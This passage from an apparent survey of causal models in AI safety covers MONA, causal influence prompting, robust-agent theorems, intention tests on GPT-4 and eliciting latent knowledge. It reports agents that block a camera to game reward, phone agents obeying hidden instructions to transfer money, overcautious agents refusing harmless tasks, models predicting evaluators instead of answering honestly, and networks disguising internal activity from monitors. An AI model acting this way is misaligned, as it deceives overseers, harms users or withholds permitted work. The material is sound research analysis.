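The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera saw the first box go in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both. MONA agents pushed in a single box, as intended. The researchers supplied the approval by calculating how useful each step would be to an agent that behaved well. When they added noise to this approval, agents had to look more than one step ahead to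 do the task well, but there was still a range of lookahead lengths at which they did so without blocking the camera.

A further experiment on loans shows that the source of the approval matters. The researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to take nationality into account, so the hacking returned even though the agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead. A diagram of this setup would have shown this risk as a path from the summary through the frozen copy's decision to the agent's utility.

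MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming setting, a model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will never carry out a longer hack, since the agent might find one by accident or have acquired the tendency elsewhere. It can also make agents less capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, made a famous move that experts at first thought was a mistake, and an overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They developed it for later systems whose plans people may be unable to follow.

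### Causal Influence Prompting

The methods above change how people train a system. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw a diagram of its own task while carrying it out, without changing how the model was trained. Their agents operated phones, ran code and used simulated online tools.

The procedure has three steps, and the agent repeats the last two until it finishes:

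1. The model reads the user's instruction and the list of available actions, identifies any risks, and builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. Software checks the result for loops and disconnected parts.
2. The agent receives the diagram as text. Before it acts, it identifies the node it has reached, considers how to be helpful, explains the harmful consequences that appear in the diagram, and judges whether it is safe to go on.
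3. After each action, the model looks for new risks in what it has just observed and revises the diagram if necessary.

No step applies a graphical criterion or computes an optimal policy. The utility nodes include outcomes to avoid, such as "Privacy Violation", so they represent what the agent should care about rather than what its training rewarded. The agent consults the diagram to make its own decision, which is closer to how the oil prospector used his than to forecasting incentives.

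Hahm and colleagues used three sets of test tasks. MobileSafetyBench has an agent control an emulated Android phone, RedCode-Exec asks it to run or write harmful code, and AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests, such as help with fraud. For comparison, they used a basic prompt and also a safety prompt that tells the agent to consider risks before it acts. These are the refusal rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

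| Test | Safety prompt | Diagram without revisions | Diagram with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench (35 risky tasks) | about 26% | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| RedCode-Exec (4,050 cases) | 30.8% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| AgentHarm (176 harmful tasks) | about 74% | 85.2% | 86.9% |

On RedCode-Exec, the harmful code achieved its purpose in 41.8 per cent of cases, down from 54.2 per cent with the safety prompt. Refusals there also rose for the other three models, from 26.0 to 48.2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 42.3 to 50.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 22.3 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-72B.

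The extra caution made agents worse at some harmless tasks. On harmless phone tasks, GPT-4o and Claude achieved the user's goal up to 14 per cent less often than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. The benchmark ends the task when an agent asks, but a real user might have agreed. Performance on AgentHarm's harmless tasks also fell, though many of these resemble the harmful ones, and Hahm and colleagues regard some of the refusals as correct. RedCode-Exec has only risky cases, so it doesn't test whether an agent has started to refuse ordinary work. The method also roughly tripled the cost of each action, although a cheaper model could write the diagrams for RedCode-Exec without affecting the results.

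They also tested the agents on ten phone tasks in which a message or post contained hidden instructions, for example to transfer money. GPT-4o resisted one of these attacks with the safety prompt and seven with the diagram. Claude went from seven to ten, Gemini from none to one, and Qwen stayed at three. The hidden instructions sometimes caused Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams. An attacker can therefore influence the diagram if the agent revises it after reading untrusted text.

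It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the diagram. The procedure also gives the model more chances to think about risk, through a separate call to look for dangers before the task and another after each action. On the phone tasks, 43 of the 54 percentage points gained over the safety prompt came with the revisions after each action. Many of the risks in these tasks appear only partway through. In one task, the user tells the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages turn out to be about planning a theft. A model that checked every new screen for dangers and wrote them in a plain list might have noticed this too.

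A general reminder to think about safety seems less effective than a diagram. Under the safety prompt for phones, the agent also has to note possible dangers before each action. In one task, a user asked GPT-4o to share the latest message, which contained a verification code. With the safety prompt, the agent noted that it should not share sensitive information, then shared the message anyway. With the diagram, it explained the consequences and asked for consent. On RedCode-Exec, the diagram raised refusals by about 16 points, and almost none of the gain came from revisions, but there too the model had made an extra call to identify the risks before it started.

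The main experiments do not include an agent that makes the same extra calls and records the same risks and consequences without nodes or arrows. If such an agent refused as many harmful tasks, the extra reflection would be enough to explain the improvement. Experimenters could also keep the nodes and shuffle the arrows to test whether the agent uses the causal links.

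## Must a capable agent hold a causal model of its environment?

A language model that draws a causal diagram when prompted may not act on one otherwise. Developers do not usually build a causal model into a system either. They train it on data without specifying what causes what. Anyone hoping to elicit a system's causal model would therefore want assurance that any system above some level of competence must have learned one during training.

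People have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a causal model of its environment. Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, proves much less than its title claims. Its "model" is only a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a rule that assigns the same action to every state would count. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Neural networks that perform many tasks without an explicit model seem to support him.

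### Robustness to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their conference slides give the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. The people in the records take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkillers are a sign of illness. But one user takes them because her doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. An assistant that has learned only how often painkillers and diseases go together may misjudge her, while one that has learned why people take painkillers can allow for her different reason.

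The theorem concerns a causal influence diagram with one decision node and one utility node. The agent may observe only some of the chance nodes. A change to the environment is a "local intervention", which replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it, and reversing a yes-or-no variable. Richens and Everitt chose these changes because one can define them without knowing the graph. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random with known probabilities.

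The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain or experiment afterwards. Most real agents have the harder task of noticing the change for themselves, so they need at least as much knowledge. For each change, the agent's regret δ is the gap between the expected utility of the best policy and that of its own policy. Richens and Everitt prove three results:

- **Optimal agents.** If δ = 0 for every mixture of local interventions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of utility.
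- **Near-optimal agents.** If regret never exceeds a small δ, the policies determine an approximate model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak arrows may be missing.
- **The converse.** Anyone who has the true causal model can work out an optimal policy for every such change, and an approximately correct model gives policies with low regret.

The first two results hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. The converse also applies to any other utility function over the same variables, so an agent that has become robust at one task has the information it would need for every other task of this kind in the same environment.

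### How choices reveal the graph

The proof is a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hospital program decides which bed to prepare for the next patient before knowing anything about them. Let X = 1 if the patient has an infection and Y = 1 if the patient has a fever. An ordinary bed has a utility of 0. Preparing an isolation bed lowers utility by 3, but raises it by 4 if the patient is infected and by another 4 if the patient has a fever, so its utility is 4X + 4Y − 3.

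Infection causes fever. Half of the hospital's patients are infected, and 80 per cent of those have a fever, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Half of all patients therefore have a fever, and 80 per cent of those are infected, so the hospital's records would look exactly the same if fever caused infection.

An investigator knows the two variables and the utility function, but not the probabilities or the direction of the arrow. She can tell the program about an intervention and see which bed it picks. Drug A clears any infection and has no other effect, which is the intervention do(X = 0). Drug B clears any infection and always causes a fever, which is do(X = 0, Y = 1). After drug B, an isolation bed has a utility of 4 − 3 = 1 whatever the graph. After drug A, the isolation bed's expected utility m depends on how many uninfected patients have a fever.

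The investigator tells the program that the next patient has received drug A with probability q and drug B otherwise. An optimal program prepares an isolation bed as long as

q·m + (1 − q)·1 > 0.

She raises q until the program switches to an ordinary bed, which happens at q = 0.3125. At that point the two beds are equally good, so m = −0.6875/0.3125 = −2.2. The switching point gives her the ratio of two expected utilities, and she can calculate the second because she already knew the first. Since m = 4·P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) − 3, the probability of fever without infection is 0.2.

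She can do the same for the other three ways of fixing one variable:

| Change under test | Mixed with | Switch at q if infection causes fever | Switch at q if fever causes infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infection | No infection, fever | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| Infection | No infection, no fever | 0.4167 | 0.5 |
| No fever | Infection, no fever | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Fever | No infection, no fever | 0.5 | 0.4167 |

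The program switches at the points in the third column. In the second row, the probability of fever is 0.8 when the patient is infected, so infection affects fever. In the last two rows, the probability of infection is 0.5, so fever does not affect infection. The investigator can therefore draw an arrow from infection to fever without observing any patients.

With more variables, she starts next to the utility node and works backwards. To find a variable's parents, she fixes all the others and checks which of them change its probabilities. Once she knows how the parents of utility behave, she can use them to study their own parents. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent that keeps utility high despite disturbances must account for how utility's parents affect it, how their parents affect them, and so on upstream. For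 variables that matter only as clues, like the step count in the calorie example, the proof repeats the procedure with the agent's other observations hidden.

If the program is only nearly optimal, it may switch too early or too late. If its expected utility can fall short of the optimum by up to 0.1, it might switch anywhere between about 0.28 and 0.34 in the first row, and the investigator could estimate the probability of fever as anything from 0.11 to 0.27. In the second row, the estimate would be between 0.74 and 0.86, so the arrow would still be obvious. But if infection raised the probability of fever only from 0.20 to 0.25, errors of this size could hide the effect, and the procedure would leave the arrow out. Richens and Everitt tested the method in simulation on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables and showed that it can recover the underlying model.

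### Robustness to only some changes

Carey replies that real systems are not robust to every shift. The theorem requires robustness to a great many shifts. With ten binary variables, each can be left alone, fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or reversed, which gives more than a million combinations, not counting mixtures of them.

Suppose the program in the hospital example wrongly assumed that fever causes infection. It would still prepare the right bed for ordinary patients, and for patients without infection, with infection, without fever and with fever, because the same bed is best under either graph in each case. An auditor who tested all five situations would find no regret and would learn nothing about the direction of the arrow. The mistake would show up only in certain mixtures. For instance, if 40 per cent of patients received drug A and the rest drug B, the program would prepare an isolation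 bed, with an expected utility of −0.28, when an ordinary bed would be better.

Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their theorems require an agent to be robust to a large set of changes. They expect agents robust to fewer changes to still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorems do not establish how much. The amount presumably depends on which changes the agent can handle and how finely its choices vary with them.

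Testing whether a system meets the theorem's condition is also difficult. To measure regret, an auditor would have to know the best policy under each change, which requires a causal model of the environment. She would also have to observe the system's choices under most of the changes that the recovery procedure uses, so by the time she confirmed that the system must have a causal model, she would have much of the data needed to recover it.

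The theorem also implies that if the training data do not determine the causal graph, no training method can guarantee the robustness the theorem assumes. In Richens and Everitt's example, a system learns to predict a label from some features, using data on how often the two occur together. As with infection and fever, such data generally do not determine which causes which, so the designers would need further assumptions or data from changed conditions. For a system trained only on passive observations, the theorem may therefore be better evidence that the system will fail under some changes than that it has a causal model.

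### When the decision changes the environment

The 2024 theorem applies only to "unmediated" tasks, in which the decision does not affect any other variable that affects utility. Classification is usually unmediated, because labelling a photograph does not change what is in it. The hospital program qualifies if its choice of bed has no effect on infection or fever. A heater controller, a robot and a news app do not qualify, because they get their utility by changing something in the world.

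This is a serious restriction for studying incentives. An instrumental control incentive on a chance node requires a path from the decision through that node to utility, and an unmediated task has no such path. The original theorem therefore covers only systems with no reason to influence their environment as a means to utility. Richens and Everitt thought the theorem could be extended, because they had assumed unmediated tasks mainly to simplify the proofs.

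*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to tasks in which the agent's actions affect the environment. It proves that agents which can adapt to changes in these tasks must have learned a causal model. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) illustrates such a task with a sprinkler controller. The month, the rain and the humidity of the lawn are chance nodes, and the utility function rewards a humid lawn and penalises wasted water. The 2024 theorem does not apply here because the controller's decision affects utility through the humidity of the lawn.

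Ceriscioli and Mohan also present an algorithm for recovering the model, which they demonstrate with single agents and in environments with several agents. The algorithm can use causal relationships that the investigator already knows. Their workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) extends the approach to decisions made in sequence.

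The algorithm relies on an "optimal policy oracle", which returns an optimal policy for any change the investigator describes. No developer has such an oracle for a news app, so the extension doesn't answer Carey's objection about limited robustness, though it does answer the objection about mediated tasks. Ceriscioli notes that what an investigator can recover depends on the type of task, how well the agent performs, and what the investigator knows in advance.

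### Agents that pursue many goals

A year after the first theorem, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a related one that does not require the environment to change. Its agent has to achieve many different goals in a single environment. This is closer to how people use a general-purpose assistant, which frequently gets new instructions.

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state and does not randomise. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or in the next step. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if,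 for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

What the investigator recovers is the set of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model. If p is the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p̂ is the estimate based on the agent's policy, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

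The proof again uses the point at which an agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot operates a worn switch that turns on a lamp with probability 0.7, and an investigator offers it two goals for 20 tries at the switch. It can press a red button first and then light the lamp at most k times, or press a blue button first and then light it more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the switch works, so it should choose the more likely result, which is "more than k" for k up to 13 and "at most k" from 14 onwards. The investigator can find this change just by seeing which button the robot presses first for each k, and she estimates the probability as (14 − ½)/20 = 0.675.

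Each try at the switch adds two subgoals, so these goals have a depth of 41. With a failure rate of zero, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 0.10 of the truth. At a depth of 401, it guarantees one within about 0.03. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 401 gives the same guarantee as a robot with a failure rate of zero on goals of depth 41. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a very accurate model to achieve long sequences of subgoals, even if its failure rate is high.

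The theorem's error bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 401 is about 0.002, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still have a very poor estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

Richens and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that agents that care only about the next step need no world model in this sense. If every action led to the same states with the same probabilities, any choice would be optimal for such goals, so an optimal short-sighted agent's choices don't limit what the probabilities could be.

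They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. These are some of the average errors:

| Greatest goal depth used | Agents with 500 steps of experience | Agents with 10,000 steps |
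|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The estimates were still fairly accurate for agents that performed well on average, which suggests that the worst-case condition is stricter than necessary. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that one can reconstruct a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model acquires one.

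The paper leaves open what an agent must know about variables it cannot observe. This gap is important because a news app never sees its readers' opinions directly. Two later papers address related questions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result, according to its title, to environments the agent can only partly observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concerns what an agent must have learned to make robust decisions under uncertainty.

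### What transition probabilities leave out

A model of transitions can be perfectly accurate without being a full causal model. Suppose a factory robot reads a machine's temperature and vibration once a minute, and the two rise and fall together within the minute. The robot can predict the next pair of readings from the current pair and its own action. It doesn't need to know whether the heat causes the vibration or the vibration causes the heat, because its predictions and best plans are the same either way.

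This changes if a technician fits a damper that stops the vibration. The machine will cool down if the vibration caused the heat, and stay hot if the heat caused the vibration. A robot that has to work well after such a change needs to know the direction of the arrow. Richens and colleagues conclude from cases like this that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they show what the agent's own actions lead to. The researchers leave it to future work to determine how much causal knowledge the 2025 theorem implies.

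Incentive analysis requires information that a model of transitions leaves out. If we apply Carey's two diagrams for the same behaviour to a recommender, its model of transitions would be the same under both, but only one diagram gives the recommender a control incentive on readers' opinions. The 2025 theorem requires a more realistic kind of competence than the 2024 theorem, but what it recovers is less useful for analysing incentives.

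### The true model and the agent's own

All these theorems are about what an agent's policy reveals of the real environment, which may differ from the subjective causal model the agent acts on. The difference hardly matters if the agent is nearly optimal under every change, because it cannot then be far wrong about anything that affects its choices. But auditors would most like to examine systems that may be wrong. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a game's matchmaking system may have learned that purchases depend on a player's knowledge of weapons when purchases really depend on the player's opinion of the weapons. Such a system would do badly if somebody changed only players' opinions, so it does not meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem, and the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned.

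Richens and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by assuming that the agent performs almost as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, with the same bound on the error. Their experiment seems to fit this version. For the agents with the least experience, using much longer goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering an inaccurate model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot help prove that capable agents must have one.

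Even for an optimal agent, the theorems establish only that its policy contains the information in a causal model. The hospital program might be a long table listing the right bed for every mixture of drugs. The investigator would recover the correct graph from it, although the program never represents fever or infection. This would not stop someone from predicting which bed the program will choose, but it would stop them from finding the model by looking inside the program, because no part of the table corresponds to the arrow from infection to fever.

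## Can an agent's causal model be read out and used?

If the designers of the news app could recover the causal model it acts on, they could look for incentives in that model rather than in their own. If the app's model has a path from recommendations through readers' opinions to clicks, the app may have an incentive to change opinions, even if the designers never thought of that path. If the path is missing, the app won't change opinions as a means to clicks, though it may still change them as a side effect. Ceriscioli suggests asking which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, because the answer might help people limit power-seeking.

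The designers could also train the app to ignore an effect it knows about. A path-specific objective requires a forecast of what readers would click on if the app had not influenced their opinions. According to Carey, designers can base this forecast on the agent's own causal model of the manipulation, or on knowledge of how users' preferences develop naturally. The second option may require expensive data about users. With the agent's model, designers could also check for the mistake in Armstrong and Gorman's example, in which a game's matchmaking system attributes purchases to the wrong cause. Carey warns that a system redesigned this way may perform worse than the original.

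Investigators can try to recover a model from a system's choices, from its answers to questions, or from the activity inside its network.

### Experiments on choices

The theorems about capable agents show how to recover a model by changing an agent's conditions and observing when its choice changes. In March 2026, Ceriscioli published a two-page plan to find out when such results can become practical algorithms. The last part of the plan concerns an agent's causal beliefs when it is suboptimal or when parts of the environment matter little to its task. The plan reports no experiments.

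*Math for AI safety* (2026) assumes that the investigator knows the agent's utility when it illustrates how choices reveal a model. This matters because a choice depends on both beliefs and values. In the hospital example, the program switched beds when the probability of drug A reached 0.3125. The investigator knew that a fever raised the value of an isolation bed by 4, so she concluded that the program expected 20 per cent of uninfected patients to have a fever. If the program actually valued an isolation bed only 3.5 more for a patient with a fever, the same switching point would mean that it expected 54 per cent of uninfected patients to have one.

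Economists have the same difficulty with people. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews methods for recovering a person's causal graph from their choices. One result needs only a single dataset, but it assumes that the utility function is known, that random errors in choice follow a particular formula, and that the graph contains no colliders of a certain kind. Even then, some graphs cannot be told apart.

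### Testing for intention

Investigators can avoid the problem of unknown utility by asking only whether an agent acted in order to bring about a particular outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

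More formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. The agent intends the outcomes of Y if

E_π[𝒰] ≤ E_π̂[𝒰 with Y fixed at the values it has under π],

and no smaller set would do. (The full definition also allows Y to be fixed only in some circumstances.) The definition uses sets because people can have several reasons, none of them sufficient. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to pay less tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits.

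This definition refers to the agent's own causal model, which investigators usually don't have. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which experimenters fix the outcome in the real environment and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative.

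Their first application is to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

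Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, by rewriting prompts so that an outcome had already happened or was certain to happen:

- A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.
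- When the experimenters gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple.
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

Taken literally, the last result means that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test cannot show whether the new wording changed GPT-4's beliefs or its goals.

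These are a few example conversations, and the experimenters had to judge whether a reply's meaning had changed. A sentence added to a prompt can also do more than fix an outcome. For instance, mentioning an ambulance changes what advice is sensible.

A negative result can also mislead. Ward and colleagues build on the older of the two definitions of intent that Carey compares. In the recommender example, their test would therefore not detect an intention to polarise users, even though the polarising posts are worth showing only because they polarise people.

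### How far behaviour predicts new choices

Auditors often want to know what a system will do in conditions they have not tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much auditors can infer about this from the system's past behaviour. They make the favourable assumptions that observers can see the agent's utility, that the agent maximises it according to its own model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where they watched the agent. The observers know nothing else about the model.

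In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Its model matches these probabilities:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at level 1, patient recovers | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure at level 1, patient does not recover | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blood pressure at level 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The data do not show how the 60 per cent of patients at level 0 would have fared at level 1. Anywhere from none to all of them might recover. The AI may therefore expect a recovery rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1 with treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 with treatment 0. Because these ranges overlap, an observer cannot predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the data equally well. In one, treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of the new patients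 and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80 per cent.

In general, observers can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. When utility is 0 or 1, the agent observes nothing beforehand, and the intervention sets Z to z, they can rule out d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

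P_d(z, 𝒰 = 1) > P_d*(z, 𝒰 = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z).

The bound is tight, so if no alternative satisfies this inequality, d* is the best choice in some model that fits all the data. Each range is 1 − P(z) wide, which is 0.6 in the example. If 90 per cent of patients had been at level 1 to begin with, the width would be only 0.1. Past behaviour is therefore most informative about conditions close to those already observed.

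Observations from several environments narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns only that some part of its environment has changed, not how, observers cannot rule out any decision, whatever data they have. The ranges widen if the agent's model is slightly wrong. In the example, the AI could rate treatment 1 worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4. If the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, this limit rises to about 0.55.

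A known diagram narrows the ranges by excluding some of the models. The calculation above allows for a hidden factor, such as fitness, that affects both blood pressure and recovery. Suppose observers knew that the AI's model included no such factor. The patients at level 1 would then be representative of everyone. The AI would expect a recovery rate of 0.4/0.4 = 1 with treatment 1 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 with treatment 0, so observers could predict that it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the ranges also narrow under a weaker assumption, that the hidden influence disappears among patients who are alike in some other measured respect. Observers may still be unable to predict the AI's choice in that case.

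The diagram must be accurate about the AI's model as well as the patients. Bellot and colleagues suggest that people could tell the AI about the missing influence so that it updates its model. Otherwise, a diagram of the environment helps predict what the AI will do only to the extent that the AI makes the same assumptions.

### Asking the system

A language model can answer questions about cause and effect, but its answers may not match the beliefs it acts on. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask. They wanted a way to train an AI system to report what it knows, whatever its internal workings turn out to be. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal influence diagrams.

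The first example is a system that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about rainfall but cannot check answers about whether the sun was shining. Sunshine therefore has no arrow to the utility node in the diagram.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's own model. A football referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes is being honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are the truthful ones. Developers might therefore hope that rewarding true answers where they can check them will produce honest answers everywhere else.

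But another policy can earn the same reward. Suppose a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. It could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer is always right during training, these two policies give identical answers. They differ later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every optimal agent will predict the evaluator instead of answering honestly. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that predicts the evaluator, as long as the training method has no preference among equally capable agents. The second result does not show how likely this is, and it does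 not cover methods that favour one agent over another because of what happens inside them.

The theorems cover only questions about the values of variables, such as whether the sun was shining. Someone who wants the system's causal model would also ask which variables affect which others. We have little reason to expect more honest answers to these questions, since developers often cannot check those answers either.

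Investigators can at least compare a system's answers with its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does this for probabilities that language models report. If a reported probability reflects all the model's information about an outcome, its choice should give no further information about that outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of illness for each of 200 patients and recommends treatment for half of them. If 50 of the 100 patients it would treat turn out to be ill, but only 10 of the other 100, its reports are right on average, but its choices depend on information it did not report. No rational agent that believed the reported probabilities would choose this way, whatever its utility function.

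This test can detect an answer that leaves something out, even if no one knows the system's goal. But a model could pass it and still misrepresent or omit which variables cause which.

In one conversation, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once the user had done so, it moved on to "banana". Its stated reason matched its behaviour, but the prompt had supplied both the goal and the causal relationship, so the match does not show whether GPT-4 can report a causal belief it acquired in training.

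### Looking inside the network

Investigators who could read a system's causal model directly would not have to trust the system's answers. Carey proposes testing whether the most advanced agents contain causal models, as researchers had begun to do with networks that play chess and Othello. In the 2022 Othello study, Li and colleagues found that a network trained on sequences of moves had developed an internal representation of the board. Bellot and colleagues count this study among the growing evidence that language models have world models, along with a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent space and time.

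A network that represents the game board keeps track of certain variables, but it may not represent the causal links between them. To show that it does, investigators would have to change one represented variable and check whether the others, and the system's choices, change as the supposed causal model predicts.

More recent methods try to read out what a language model believes. Friedl and colleagues cite 2025 work on "activation oracles", language models trained to explain the internal activity of networks. They also cite a 2024 study of "quirky" language models, which have hidden knowledge that researchers can use to test elicitation methods. Reading out particular beliefs is a step towards a causal model, but investigators would still need to learn how the beliefs depend on one another and which affect the system's decisions.

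Carey points out that an agent's knowledge is often spread over thousands or millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is not always easy to read or change. This is a problem for designers who want an agent to ignore one effect, because the weights that store knowledge of that effect may also store other knowledge.

Another difficulty arises if people use the results in training, for example by lowering a system's reward when they see in its internal activity that it is planning to deceive them. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Everitt, Ward and colleagues, 2023) represents this as a path from the network's internals through the interpretation to the reward. The path admits a control incentive on the interpretation, so the system may get more reward by disguising its internal activity.

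This analysis treats the system's internal activity as the decision, although one would expect the decision to be its visible behaviour. Everitt and colleagues defend this by imagining that people reward different behaviour and retrain the network. The network's weights and internal activity would change, but the way its output depends on that activity would not. If investigators only read the network and never use what they find to train it, this particular path to reward is missing.

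The same post raises the question of how researchers could combine experiments on behaviour with studies of a network's internals to recover an agent's subjective causal model, with more promised for the next post. When a reader later asked where that post was, Everitt replied that it had been delayed and that its content would come largely from his paper with Richens on robust agents, in which they recover models from behaviour alone.

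### When the system's variables are not ours

With any method, investigators have to know what the system's variables refer to. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a difference between the system's concepts and ours an ontology mismatch. The sprinkler whose sensor does not detect the gardener's "violet" is a simple case.

The news app might have no separate variable for readers' political opinions, only one that predicts clicks well but mixes opinions with mood, tiredness and time of day. An investigator might label this variable "mood" and conclude that the app takes no account of opinions, even though the app could raise the variable by changing readers' opinions. If the designers then trained the app to ignore its effect on "mood", they would also remove its incentive for some harmless behaviour, such as suggesting shorter articles at night.

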